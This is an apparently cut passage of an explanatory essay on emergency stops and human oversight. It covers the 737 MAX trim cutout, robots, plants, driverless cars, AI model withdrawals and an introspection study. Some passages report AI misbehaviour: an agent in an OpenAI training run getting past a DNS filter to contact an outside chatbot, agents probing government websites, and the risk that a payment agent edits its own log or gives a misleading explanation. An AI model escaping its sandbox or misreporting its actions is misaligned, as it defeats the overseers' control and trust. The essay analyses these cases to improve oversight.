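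The same safeguards would suit the small program that checks an agent's payments against the supplier register. It should be allowed to hold a payment but not to send or redirect one. Before holding a payment that an employee has ordered, it could compare the account number with a second record, such as the supplier's latest verified invoice. If both records are out of date, the program will block a correct payment, so a second employee needs a way to release it after phoning the supplier.

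## When stopping or cutting out the automation causes harm

The crew of Qantas Flight 72 had a button that would have removed one faulty unit's air data and left the rest of the automation working. Many machines have no control this selective, and switching off their automation can take away something the operator still needs. Stopping a machine also leaves it in its current state, which may be dangerous.

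### Two switches between the pilots

The stabilizer of a Boeing 737 is the small horizontal wing on its tail. Changing the stabilizer's angle, called trimming, holds the plane's nose up or down so that pilots don't have to keep pulling or pushing on the control column. An electric motor turns a long screw that raises or lowers the stabilizer's front edge. Pilots normally run the motor with a thumb switch on the control wheel, but they can also move the stabilizer by hand with a large wheel in the cockpit, connected to it by cables.

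Pilots use two cutout switches between the seats when the motor moves the stabilizer wrongly. On the 737 NG, the model before the MAX, the left switch could disable the pilots' thumb switches, and the right one, labelled AUTO PILOT, could disable only the automatic trim, according to flight manuals reviewed for *Boeing altered key switches in 737 Max cockpit* (Baker and Gates, 2019). On the MAX, Boeing relabelled the switches as primary and backup, and either one cuts power to the motor. A pilot who uses them to stop the automatic trim therefore also loses the thumb switches and can trim only with the hand wheel.

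The MAX also had a new automatic function called MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. The aircraft's engines differed in size and position from those of earlier 737s, and Boeing added MCAS to keep the handling similar. It trimmed the nose down when the angle of attack was high. The original version relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time.

MCAS also bypassed an older protection. On earlier 737s, pilots could stop any nose-down trim by pulling the control column well back, but MCAS could keep trimming the nose down despite the pull. Pilots could interrupt MCAS with the thumb switch, but it started again five seconds after they released the switch if the sensor still gave a high reading.

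### Flight 302

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa for Nairobi on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board. The table shows the trim during the six-minute flight, using the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) and some readings from the bureau's earlier *Aircraft Accident Investigation Preliminary Report* (2019). One unit of trim is one degree of stabilizer angle, and a lower number means the stabilizer is set to push the nose further down.

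| Time (UTC) | Event | Trim afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 05:38:44 | The left angle-of-attack sensor starts to give false readings, soon reaching 74.5° against 15.3° on the right | 5.6 |
| 05:39:23 | The autopilot engages at the third attempt and disconnects itself after 32 seconds | 4.6 |
| 05:40:00 | MCAS trims nose-down for 9 seconds | 2.1 |
| 05:40:14 | The captain trims nose-up with his thumb switch for 2 seconds | 2.3 |
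| 05:40:22 | MCAS trims nose-down again until the captain interrupts it | 0.4 |
| 05:40:28 | The captain trims nose-up for 9 seconds | 2.3 |
| 05:40:38 | The crew move the switches to cutout | 2.3 |
| 05:40:43 | MCAS sends a third command, and the stabilizer does not move | 2.3 |
| 05:41:49 | The first officer tries the hand wheel and reports that it is not working | Between 2.3 and 2.1 |
| 05:43:11 | With the switches on again, the crew make two brief nose-up inputs | 2.3 |
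| 05:43:21 | MCAS trims nose-down for about 5 seconds | 1.0 |
| 05:43:44 | The recorders stop | About 1 |

The cutout itself worked. The flight recorder did not log the switch positions, but it logged a third MCAS command during which the stabilizer did not move, so the investigators knew the motor had no power. For the next two and a half minutes, MCAS could not move the stabilizer any further.

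However, the trim was still far too low, and the pilots had to pull on the column with an average force of 94 pounds (43 kilograms) to hold the nose up. The nose rose when both pulled and sank when only one did. The engines stayed near take-off power throughout, and the airspeed passed the aircraft's maximum operating speed of 340 knots.

The crew evidently turned the switches back on so that they could use their thumb switches again. This also restored MCAS, which moved the trim from 2.3 to 1.0. The nose went from half a degree above the horizon to almost eight degrees below it in three and a half seconds. The aircraft was doing about 500 knots when the recording ended, and everyone on board died. MCAS had also acted on a false sensor reading on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed in Indonesia in October 2018. The two accidents killed 346 people.

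The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2022) disputed parts of the Ethiopian account and published its comments itself because the final report had left them out. It concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane. According to Flightradar24, the NTSB also wanted the probable cause to include the airline's failure to prepare its crews for uncommanded trim. These disputes concern why the sensor failed and how well the crew responded, not the trim positions in the table, which come from the flight recorder.

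### Nine seconds by motor, 37 turns by hand

In its first activation MCAS moved the trim by 2.5 units, from 4.6 to 2.1, in nine seconds. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau puts the hand wheel at about 15 turns per unit. Reversing that one movement would have taken:

- with the thumb switch, about 12 seconds at the rate of the captain's longest input, which moved the trim by 1.9 units in 9 seconds;
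- with the hand wheel, 2.5 × 15 = 37.5 turns, or about 38 seconds at one turn a second.

The assumed rate of one turn a second is generous for someone turning a stiff wheel in a shaking cockpit. The first officer gave up about five seconds after a sound like the wheel's handle being folded out. Even if the wheel had turned easily, five turns in that time would have moved the trim by only a third of a unit.

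He probably could not turn the trim wheel at all. Peter Lemme, a former Boeing engineer, explains why in satcom.guru's *Trim Cutout with Severe Out-of-Trim Stabilizer can be difficult to recover* (2019). When a pilot pulls the column back, the elevators at the rear of the stabilizer tilt up and the air pushes that end down. The stabilizer turns on a pivot, like a seesaw, so its front edge presses upwards against the screw. To trim the nose up, the pilots have to wind the front edge down against that force, so pulling harder to keep the aircraft level makes the wheel harder to turn.

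Higher speed makes this worse, because the force of the air rises roughly with the square of the airspeed. The speed rose from 332 to about 367 knots between the cutout and when the crew restored power, enough to increase the load by about 22% at the same angles.

Boeing once taught a way around the problem. Lemme quotes a 1982 training manual for the 737-200 that calls it the "roller coaster". The pilot raises the nose well above the horizon, relaxes the pull, turns the trim wheel while the nose falls, and repeats this until the aircraft is in trim. Flight 302 was only 1,500 feet above the airport when the crew used the cutout switches, and its pilots were already struggling to raise the nose. The milder advice in a 737 NG manual is that turning the wheel may take both pilots and that changing speed may ease the load.

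The captain could have restored the trim to 4.6 by holding the thumb switch for eleven more seconds before the cutout. A note at the bottom of Boeing's checklist suggested using electric trim to relieve the forces before the cutout, and Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that pilots would do this. According to the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), a review by independent experts for the US aviation regulator, the company's engineers had considered repeated MCAS activations and judged them no worse than a single activation, because they expected pilots to cancel each one completely.

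### Why Boeing joined the two switches

Boeing told Baker and Gates that its runaway stabilizer procedure had historically called for using both switches, so the company had made their function match the procedure. It kept two switches so that the cockpit would stay the same for crews.

The evidence supports Boeing on the procedure. A veteran 737 test pilot and an American Airlines captain both told Baker and Gates that they could think of no procedure that used only one switch. Lemme, one of the strongest critics of the change, also writes on satcom.guru that none existed. So although the NG was wired to provide the narrower control, nobody had trained pilots to use it alone.

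Lemme objects that Boeing gave up a useful option for no clear benefit. MCAS sent its commands along the same path as the autopilot, so the old right-hand switch would have stopped it and left the thumb switches working. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing could have told crews to use that switch alone, and Lemme has no doubt that this would have saved Flight 302. Doug Moss, an aviation consultant and former airline pilot, replied that a pilot pulling with 80 to 100 pounds of force is in no state to diagnose faults and needs something instinctive.

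The FAA review found that separate switches "would serve no purpose with the current checklist procedures" and warned that a wrong choice could make matters worse. This describes the checklists fairly, but it assumes they are fixed, when a regulator or manufacturer can rewrite them.

Another reply to Moss is that a crew can throw both switches at once, without diagnosing anything, and restore one later when they have had time to think. The crew of Flight 302 did try to restore their electric trim, after two and a half minutes. With the NG's switches, they could have turned on only the left one, which would have restored the thumb switches and left the automatic trim off. Nobody has shown that they would have picked the correct switch, but the MAX's switches gave them no way to restore the thumb switches without the automatic trim.

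Stopping MCAS was the right thing to do. The harm came from having only one kind of cutout, which also disabled the fastest way to undo what MCAS had already done. Boeing responded by restricting MCAS and left the switches as they were. The redesigned system compares both sensors and shuts itself off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once per event, and its power is limited so that the pilots can still control the nose with the column.

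### Cutting the power to a balancing robot

Unlike a robot arm bolted to the floor, a two-legged robot needs power to stay upright, because its motors must make small corrections many times a second. If it loses power and its joints have no brakes, its legs fold. If brakes lock the joints, the robot becomes rigid. *AI-SafeHumanRobot*, a project description from the German university RPTU, compares a humanoid in this state to a standing pendulum that will fall over uncontrollably.

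A statue with its weight directly above two flat feet may stay up until someone bumps into it. A robot caught in the middle of a step will not. In the simplest model of walking, all the mass sits at a height h above the foot. To come to rest while moving forward at speed v, the robot has to put its next foot down at a distance

v × √(h/g)

ahead of its centre of mass, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². For a robot walking at 1 m/s with its centre of mass 1 metre up, that is 1 × √(1/9.81) = 0.32 metres. It therefore has to take another step in order to stop. If the brakes lock its legs before that foot lands, it topples.

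The fall speeds up quickly. In the same model, a centre of mass that is 3 centimetres past the edge of the feet will be about 34 centimetres past it one second later. A 60-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops 0.85 metres releases about 500 joules, as much as a five-kilogram toolbox falling ten metres. Someone who presses the emergency stop because the robot has come too close could make it fall on them.

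The alternative is to lower the robot under control before removing the power:

1. The robot takes whatever step it needs to get both feet under its weight.
2. It bends its knees and hips while keeping its centre of mass above the feet.
3. It kneels, sits or puts its hands on the ground, so that it can rest there without balancing.
4. Only then do its motors lose power.

In factory robot terminology, this is a category 1 stop with an unusually long first phase. During that phase, which lasts a second or two, the robot needs working motors, a charged battery, a tilt reading, enough clear floor and a working balance controller, which may be the part that has failed. A Simplex design would keep in reserve a simple, verified controller that can only lower the robot.

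Controlled lowering is also slow for someone whose hand is already in the robot's grip. A designer could have the arms stop separately, releasing or freezing at once while the legs stay powered. The robot could then not use its arms for balance, so engineers would have to test whether the legs alone can keep it balanced.

The RPTU project is more ambitious. For machines with more than 50 moving axes, its partners want an AI-based safety system that judges the situation from the robot's own viewpoint and chooses a safe movement. They also intend to develop a way to certify it. The project description reports no test results. If the partners succeed, the protection will depend on large learned models, which engineers find much harder to verify than a relay.

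ISO is preparing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". It covers two-legged, four-legged and wheeled balancing robots in workplaces closed to the public, but excludes household robots and those whose speed and direction a person controls directly. In June 2026 it was a committee draft at stage 30.20, meaning the committee's members had begun to review it. A draft at this stage still has to go through a wider vote, and its requirements can change. A separate second part will cover installing such robots in a particular workplace.

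A balancing robot is the clearest case in which stopping itself is the problem, if stopping means cutting the power or locking the joints. The robot has no dependable safe state when it is upright and unpowered, so a better stop button would not help. It has to move to a safe position before it stops.

### Why a chemical plant shuts down in order

Perez called the shutdown of a process plant "sequenced" because the material inside keeps reacting, or stays hot, after the machinery stops.

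In a stirred tank where two liquids react and give off heat, cold water pumped through a jacket around the tank carries the heat away. If an operator cuts all the power, the pump that feeds in fresh liquid stops, which helps, but so do the stirrer and the cooling pump. The liquids already in the tank keep reacting, with no cooling water flowing to carry away the heat.

With invented but plausible numbers, the tank holds 10,000 kilograms of liquid, the reaction gives off 200 kilowatts, and each kilogram needs 2 kilojoules to warm by one degree. Without cooling, the temperature rises by 200 / (10,000 × 2) = 0.01 degrees a second, or 0.6 degrees a minute. That seems slow. But many reactions run about twice as fast for every ten degrees of warming, and so give off heat twice as fast:

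- the first ten degrees take about 12 minutes;
- the next ten take 6 minutes;
- the ten after that take 3 minutes.

The times halve at each step, so they total no more than about 24 minutes. By then the calculated temperature is rising almost without limit. In a real tank the ingredients would run out, perhaps after the liquid had boiled and the pressure had burst a seal.

A safe shutdown takes the same equipment out of service in a particular order. The controller first closes the feed valve, leaving the stirrer and cooling water on. After the remaining liquid has reacted and the temperature has fallen, it may release the pressure through a vent system. It turns off the stirrer and cooling pump last. In an oil heater, the burners similarly have to go out before the pump stops, because oil standing still in red-hot tubes can break down into solid carbon and damage them.

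Engineers can prepare for a total loss of power by choosing whether each valve opens or closes without it. One spring can close the feed valve and another can open the cooling valve. Springs can't run a pump, however, so a plant that needs pumped cooling also needs backup power or a water tank high enough to supply the cooling water by gravity.

The danger here comes from stopping everything at once. The operator doesn't need separate stops, since the safety controller can run the whole shutdown sequence from a single button. The main power switch bypasses that sequence, so it should be hard to confuse with the button.

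### The car that pulled over

On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to about 7 miles an hour. She was seriously injured.

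Pulling over was a safety feature. Developers of driverless cars commonly program them to pull over to the kerb when something goes wrong, because a car that stops in a traffic lane may be hit from behind or block an ambulance. According to Cruise's recall notice of November 2023, the software wrongly classed the crash as a side impact, which it was programmed to respond to by pulling over. Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the collision for Cruise's lawyers, found that a side camera had the woman's legs in view. The software detected them briefly but did not recognise or track them as part of a person.

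Stopping did no harm in this case, and the car could stop in more than one way. It first made the right kind of stop, then switched to another because its information about the accident was wrong. Extra stopping options help only if the person or program choosing between them has correct information about what happened.

Cruise recalled all 950 of its driverless cars and changed the software so that they would stay put after a crash of this kind. Under this rule, some cars will block a lane after a minor scrape until a person has checked them, but that is still better than pulling over if anyone might be under the car. If dragging someone is 10,000 times as bad as blocking the lane, the car should pull over only when the chance that a person is underneath is below one in 10,000, and a program that has just misclassified a collision can't estimate that chance reliably.

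### Two broad stops at AI companies

Withdrawing an AI model seldom hurts anyone physically, but it can stop far more work than the problem requires. In June 2026, a US government order to sort users by nationality led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5. Anthropic also withdrew a related model, Mythos 5.

Customers the order did not bar also lost access to the models. If one user in ten had been barred, nine permitted users would have lost access for each person the government wanted to exclude. Agents built on the models may also have stopped mid-task.

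Refusing a request according to who is making it is harder than blocking an account, and Anthropic had no way to do it. A network address suggests where a user is, but not their nationality. A company's key may serve employees from thirty countries and, if the company sells an app, the app's users, whom Anthropic has never dealt with. To tell these people apart, Anthropic would have had to check identities itself, require its business customers to do the same, and attach the result to each request. It would also have had to store sensitive data about many people who had done nothing wrong.

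A cheaper intermediate step would be to withdraw the model from everyone and readmit users in groups as they prove they are eligible. Large organisations with staff records could return first. Everyone would still lose access at the start, but most people would lose it for less time. Anthropic's difficulty was therefore that it had only one kind of stop that met the order. A company that expects such orders can build a system for sorting users in advance, though it may reasonably decide that the loss of privacy outweighs the risk of an occasional shutdown.

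OpenAI's pause three months later began with a single training run. On 20 September 2026 an agent in that run got past a filter on DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run. By 25 September the company had said it would also pause all other training, evaluation and inference with tool use for its most capable models, and that it was defining tool use broadly. Inference is the ordinary running of a trained model. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to OpenAI's agents probing US government websites over the summer.

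Besides delaying training, the pause held up evaluations, which a company uses to find out what its models do when they have tools. Some of those tests might show when it is safe to resume. OpenAI said it would restart only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and gave no date.

OpenAI could have responded more narrowly only if it could trust the isolation of its test environment. The company can stop one run and let the rest continue if each run has its own barrier and it can show that the other barriers are sound. But when many runs rely on the same kind of filter, a flaw in one suggests that the others have it too, and ending a single run does not fix the shared flaw. In that case, OpenAI could justify a broad pause even though only one agent had been caught.

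The fault in this case was apparently the lack of an intermediate setting, rather than stopping itself. OpenAI could end a single run, and the wording of its pause suggests that models could still answer questions without tools. But it seems to have had no setting in which its most capable models could use tools inside a sealed network with no route to the internet. With such a network, its staff could have continued at least some of the safety tests while they repaired the filter.

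## Whether people can use the controls in time

To prevent harm with a control, someone has to notice the problem, work out roughly what it is and decide to act in time. How long this takes varies greatly, even when the control is a single button.

### One escalator, two accidents

The man who died after the escalator accident in Somerville fell at Davis station at about five in the morning on 27 February 2026. More than a dozen people passed him in the next 22 minutes, according to Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026). Two of them briefly tried to help. An inspector was on duty but was doing the tasks for opening the station. Perez says the first call for help came about twenty minutes after the fall, while Infobae says nobody had yet contacted emergency services when an employee stopped the escalator at 5:21.

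After his death the transit authority, the MBTA, ran a campaign reminding riders that they could press the stop button. In late July the same escalator caught another rider's clothing. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that this time the person ahead pressed the button, and the rider escaped with a hand injury. Perez, citing the Boston press, gives the time as about two minutes.

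The campaign may explain the faster response in July, but the accidents differed in other ways too. In July the helper was on the escalator, directly ahead of the person who fell, whereas riders in February were passing on the staircase alongside. News coverage of the death may also have taught regular passengers about the button without any campaign. One case before the campaign and one after can't separate these explanations. For that, the MBTA would need to know how long it took to stop the escalator after every serious fall, at many stations, before and after the campaign. The two accidents show that the same button can go unused for twenty minutes or be used within two, so its reliability is a poor guide to how soon anyone will press it.

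The bystanders' behavior in February was not typical, either. Perez cites a study of security-camera footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. Even at Davis station, two people pulled at the trapped man. They were willing to help but did not think to stop the machine, and a reminder about the button might prompt people like them to do so.

Publicizing emergency controls can encourage misuse. Washington's transit authority once did not advertise its escalator stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator. The British train operator Greater Anglia counted 219 malicious uses of emergency alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each.

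### Pilots who land anyway

Airline pilots have the training that escalator riders lack, and a written rule for when to abandon a landing. If the aircraft is below a set height and still too fast, too high or badly lined up with the runway, the approach is unstable and the crew should go around, which means adding power, climbing away and trying again. Only about 3% of unstable approaches end in a go-around, according to a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites.

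Most unstable approaches still end in a safe landing, and a go-around uses fuel, delays passengers and carries some risk of its own, so the 97% figure doesn't mean that pilots are wrong that often. A pilot who sees the speed coming down may judge correctly that the landing will work. But every safe landing makes the rule look less necessary. When an approach can't be saved, the crew has a few seconds to recognise that it differs from the ones that ended safely.

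Operators' reluctance to use costly stops probably plays a part here too. Machines that ask permission also rely on people to block harmful actions. In the off-switch game's 60% example, asking a person who blocked only 3% of harmful actions would be almost worthless. Aviation has responded with automated warnings that are hard for pilots to ignore. These help the crew notice the problem but leave the decision to them.

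### Bainbridge's argument about lost practice

Pilots can at least rehearse a go-around, but in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation often takes away the practice people need to take over when it fails.

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge thought this made people worse at both. Manual skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months watching may be clumsy when she takes the controls. By then something has gone wrong, and the task needs more skill than usual.

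The operator may also lack a current picture of the process. Bainbridge described plant operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has just been called in by an alarm doesn't have that time. Constant monitoring would keep her up to date, but vigilance experiments had found that people can't maintain effective attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails.

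The most reliable automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators get the least practice on the job. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the system manually for part of each shift where possible and otherwise practice on simulators, although simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen.

Bainbridge's argument applies much more strongly to controls for running a system by hand than to a stop button, because pressing a button takes almost no skill that could fade, while holding a chemical process steady by hand takes a great deal. She similarly argued that machines should shut down automatically where doing so is simple and cheap, and that the difficulty lies with systems that someone has to keep stable, such as aircraft. But someone still has to notice when to press a stop button. Herrmann notes that people surrounded by many automated processes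 will not have the time or capacity to watch each one in detail. An employee who has approved 400 correct payments in a row, for example, is poorly placed to notice an error in the next one.

### Three seconds to take the wheel, twenty to judge the traffic

Bainbridge's argument had little measurement behind it, but researchers who study automated cars have since timed part of what she described. In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator while the car drives itself. The researchers then signal the volunteer to take over and record how long the volunteer takes to steer, brake or switch off the automation.

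*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined results from 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers were quicker when the situation was urgent or when they had already practised a takeover, and slower when holding a phone or tablet. Times vary much more without urgency. When Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control in ordinary conditions, after either monitoring the car or reading, the drivers took from about 2 to 26 seconds.

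After touching the wheel, drivers still need time to understand the traffic around them and steady their steering. In *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (2017), Lu, Coster and de Winter showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting between 1 and 20 seconds. After each clip, the participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and estimated their relative speeds. The positions became more accurate with longer clips, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, while the speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds after a takeover to steady their steering.

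The distances below are for a car travelling at 30 metres a second, or 108 km/h.

| What the driver has regained | Time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Hands or feet on the controls | About 2.7 s on average | About 80 m |
| A fair idea of where the other cars are | 7 to 12 s | 210 to 360 m |
| A good idea of how fast they are moving | 20 s or more | 600 m or more |
| Steady steering | 35 to 40 s | 1,050 to 1,200 m |

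The rows come from different experiments, so they do not describe one driver's progress. They still suggest why a driver can take over quickly but badly. She may have her hands on the wheel after three seconds and swerve into a lane she has not had time to check.

Braking requires less knowledge of the traffic than changing lanes does, which favours a simple stop control for someone who takes over late, as long as stopping is safe. A sudden stop in the fast lane may not be safe. The evidence for this is indirect, because none of these four studies compared a plain stop with a larger set of controls. Simulator volunteers also know they won't be hurt and usually expect something to happen, so real drivers who have trusted a car for months could easily be slower to respond.

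### Correct alarms and missing answers

Better displays ought to help people understand a fault faster, but people can still mistake its cause. At 2:51 a.m. on 15 November 2014, control room alarms at DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, showed high pressure in equipment inside a manufacturing building. Staff blamed a familiar problem with water collecting in the vent pipes. The real cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. Perez cites the accident as a case where alarms sounded but the control room staff failed to interpret them properly.

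The pressure readings were correct, but they fit both a harmless cause and a deadly one, and the staff's experience suggested the harmless one. More pressure alarms would probably have made little difference, but measuring what was in the pipe might have helped. This is a reason to choose monitoring based on which faults it lets staff distinguish, rather than how many readings it provides.

Sometimes people need only one more piece of information, such as confirmation that their alarm was received. At Holland Park station on the London Underground in 2013, an electrical fault in a motor filled a carriage with smoke. Passengers pulled the alarm, which worked as designed, but they saw little or no response and could not open the doors. About thirteen of them, including children, climbed out of the ends of the carriages onto the track. Ten years later, around 100 people left a train at Clapham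 Common in a similar way. A prompt announcement that the driver had received the alarm might have kept many of them on board. Similarly, an employee who presses stop on an AI agent and sees no confirmation may press it again or start unplugging whatever else she can find.

### When hundreds of cars ask for help at once

One person can look after many machines if they rarely need help at the same time. Waymo's driverless taxis depend on this. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The company acknowledges that requests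 for confirmation spiked and that the backlog led to delays, which added to the congestion.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. Waymo disclosed these figures to California's regulator, and *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) repeats them. Some later accounts mistake the number of stops for the number of cars and describe more than 1,500 stalled cars. The car eventually drove on after 96% of the stops, and someone had to retrieve about 60 cars.

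KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide. SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, recorded that the company declined to give the ratio at the same hearing, so the figure is somewhat uncertain. If it is right, each operator covers about 43 cars. If each car requests help once an hour and each request takes 30 seconds, an operator is busy for about 21 minutes an hour. But if the 829 cars in the blackout all requested help within the same minute, each operator would get about 12 requests, and the last cars would wait more than five minutes, even with all 70 operators at work.

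A power cut removes the slack because the requests are no longer independent. It is a common-cause failure for the people supervising the cars, as the loss of a shared power supply is for a machine and its emergency stop. The waiting cars also added to the work by blocking one another, as shown in images cited by Stanford CIS, an internet-law centre at Stanford University. Someone has to move certain cars before the rest can leave, which is difficult if remote staff deal with each car separately.

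People in the street had trouble reaching Waymo. According to SFMTA, a firefighter blocked by a Waymo car first tries hand signals. If they fail, the firefighter speaks to Waymo through the car's external speaker and microphone. A remote worker may then move the car, or Waymo can release it for the fire crew to drive away. Every step after the hand signals depends on someone at Waymo answering.

That afternoon and evening, the city's emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, lasting two hours and 36 minutes in total. One call took 53 minutes, most of it on hold. A stopped Waymo car blocked an ambulance that dispatchers had sent at 5:14 p.m. City staff called the company at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55, but reports of incidents peaked between six and eight. SFMTA admits that the city's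 records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout. The records also show an earlier case, on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls to the hotline, totalling 38 minutes, without an effective response.

Fortune (2025) reports that Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The cars stopped when unsure and asked a person, as cautious designers often recommend. That rule is sensible for one car, but with hundreds of cars following it at the same time, the company needed a way to answer them as a group.

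Waymo's director of product management told city supervisors that the company can now send an instruction to its whole fleet during a regional power cut, so that cars at dark traffic lights need not request help, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This should prevent another such surge of requests. An earthquake that blocks streets in many different ways would be harder to handle with one instruction. A California law also requires companies, by 1 July 2026, to staff a line on which first responders can reach a human operator within 30 seconds. KQED's account of the rule covers how soon someone must answer, but a car can still block an ambulance long after that.

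### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Single accidents can't show how often people intervene in time. Perez's study of AI incidents offers better evidence, finding no stop in roughly 80% of 1,213 cases. That figure covers more than slow reactions, because in many of those cases there was no working control, or nobody had a clear right to use one.

In physical accidents, such as those involving vehicles and robots, and in incidents involving AI agents, the missing element was mostly the technical capacity to stop the system. In cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, it was mostly clear authority to intervene. The riders in Somerville had both a button and permission to press it. Quicker or better-trained operators would therefore have helped in only some of these cases. Perez also found that stops became more likely as systems became more autonomous. Companies may watch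 such systems more closely, or their failures may be easier to see.

Perez started with about 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection run by the Responsible AI Collaborative. Two language models from rival laboratories classified the incidents independently, which catches some careless errors. But models trained on much of the same text may misread a report in the same way, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The models also had to judge whether someone could have stopped the system, which may not be clear from a short news report.

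The database also underrepresents accidents that people prevented, because it relies on public reports and prevented accidents are seldom news. Suppose people stop 500 out of 1,000 dangerous events in time. If 10% of the stopped events and 40% of the others reach the database, it will contain 50 stopped events and 200 that nobody stopped. A researcher would find no stop in 80% of the records, although people had stopped half of the events. The database can also make stops look more common than they are, because it leaves out harms that nobody noticed and therefore nobody stopped.

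## Whether controls and readings hold when the machine is at fault

Someone who reaches the controls in time still needs them to work, and needs correct readings to decide which control to use. A common-cause failure can disable the controls and corrupt the readings together, because the faulty part may both carry the stop command and supply the readings.

The robot's gripper could also stop four millimetres too far to the left when the stored position is correct, if a motor has slipped against its encoder, the sensor that counts the motor's turns. The controller moves the arm until the encoder gives the right count, so the log and the teach pendant both show the correct position. A technician can find the error in seconds with a ruler, because the ruler doesn't rely on the encoder.

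### The bank statement, the log and the explanation

For an AI agent, the closest thing to an independent measurement is a record that someone else keeps. An employee who suspects a payment agent of paying the wrong accounts has three kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Who or what produces it | What can make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bank statement | The bank | Errors or delays at the bank, or payments from an account that nobody checks |
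| Log | The harness, the program that carries out the model's requests | A bug or crash in the harness, or an agent that can edit the file |
| Explanation | The model, when someone asks | The fault behind the wrong payments, false statements in the model's input, or a plausible guess |

A fault in the model can't change the bank's payment records. It normally can't change the log either, because the harness writes the log itself. But if the agent has a command line on the same computer, it may be able to edit the log. The company can prevent this by immediately sending each entry to a second computer that accepts new entries but no changes. Even an intact log only covers what the harness sent and received, so it may include a payment instruction but not whether the bank carried it out.

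Agreement between two pieces of evidence means little if they have the same origin. If an agent takes an outdated account number from last year's supplier file, the payment will go to the wrong account. The log will accurately include that number, and the model may accurately explain that it checked the number against the supplier file, so their agreement doesn't show that the payment was correct.

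Comparing separate records can also reveal something that neither contains. Investigators inferred the position of Flight 302's cutout switches this way. Similarly, if a payment appears on the bank statement but not in the log, another program may be using the agent's key.

### Testing whether a model can detect a change in itself

A model's explanation would be more useful if the model could observe its own internal state and describe it accurately. To test whether it can, researchers need to know what the state is. Lindsey (2026) therefore created the state using activation steering, in the Anthropic study *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

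Lindsey derived a pattern for a concept such as "bread" from the model's activations, the internal values it computes while running. In a new conversation, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought", added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. If the concept had appeared first, the model could have inferred the injection by reading its own text.

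Claude Opus 4.1, the newest model in the study, succeeded in about 20% of trials under the best settings. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. The injected patterns did not make it answer yes more often to unrelated questions, so they were not simply pushing it towards agreement.

Suppose, generously, that a model detected real faults at the same 20% rate, and that 100 of 1,000 runs were faulty. An operator who asked the model about every run would get 20 correct alarms. The other 980 runs would include 80 faulty ones, or 8.2%, compared with 10% of all runs, so she would learn almost nothing from a denial. She would learn more from an alarm, but zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, she would get 27 false alarms along with the 20 correct ones.

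She would also have to know what to ask. When Lindsey left out the explanation of the experiment and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, it appeared to detect the injection in just 2 of 50 trials. In another trial, with the pattern for "ocean" injected, the model denied any injected thought but added that the ocean remained calm, so a reader could see the fault in the denial itself.

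In another experiment, Lindsey put the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, and the model called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also added the "bread" pattern to the model's earlier activations, the model accepted the word as intended. A fault in a model's internal state can therefore also change the model's account of what it meant to do. An investigator who asks why it made a payment may get an answer that presents a payment caused by the fault as intended.

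### Detecting a fault without identifying it

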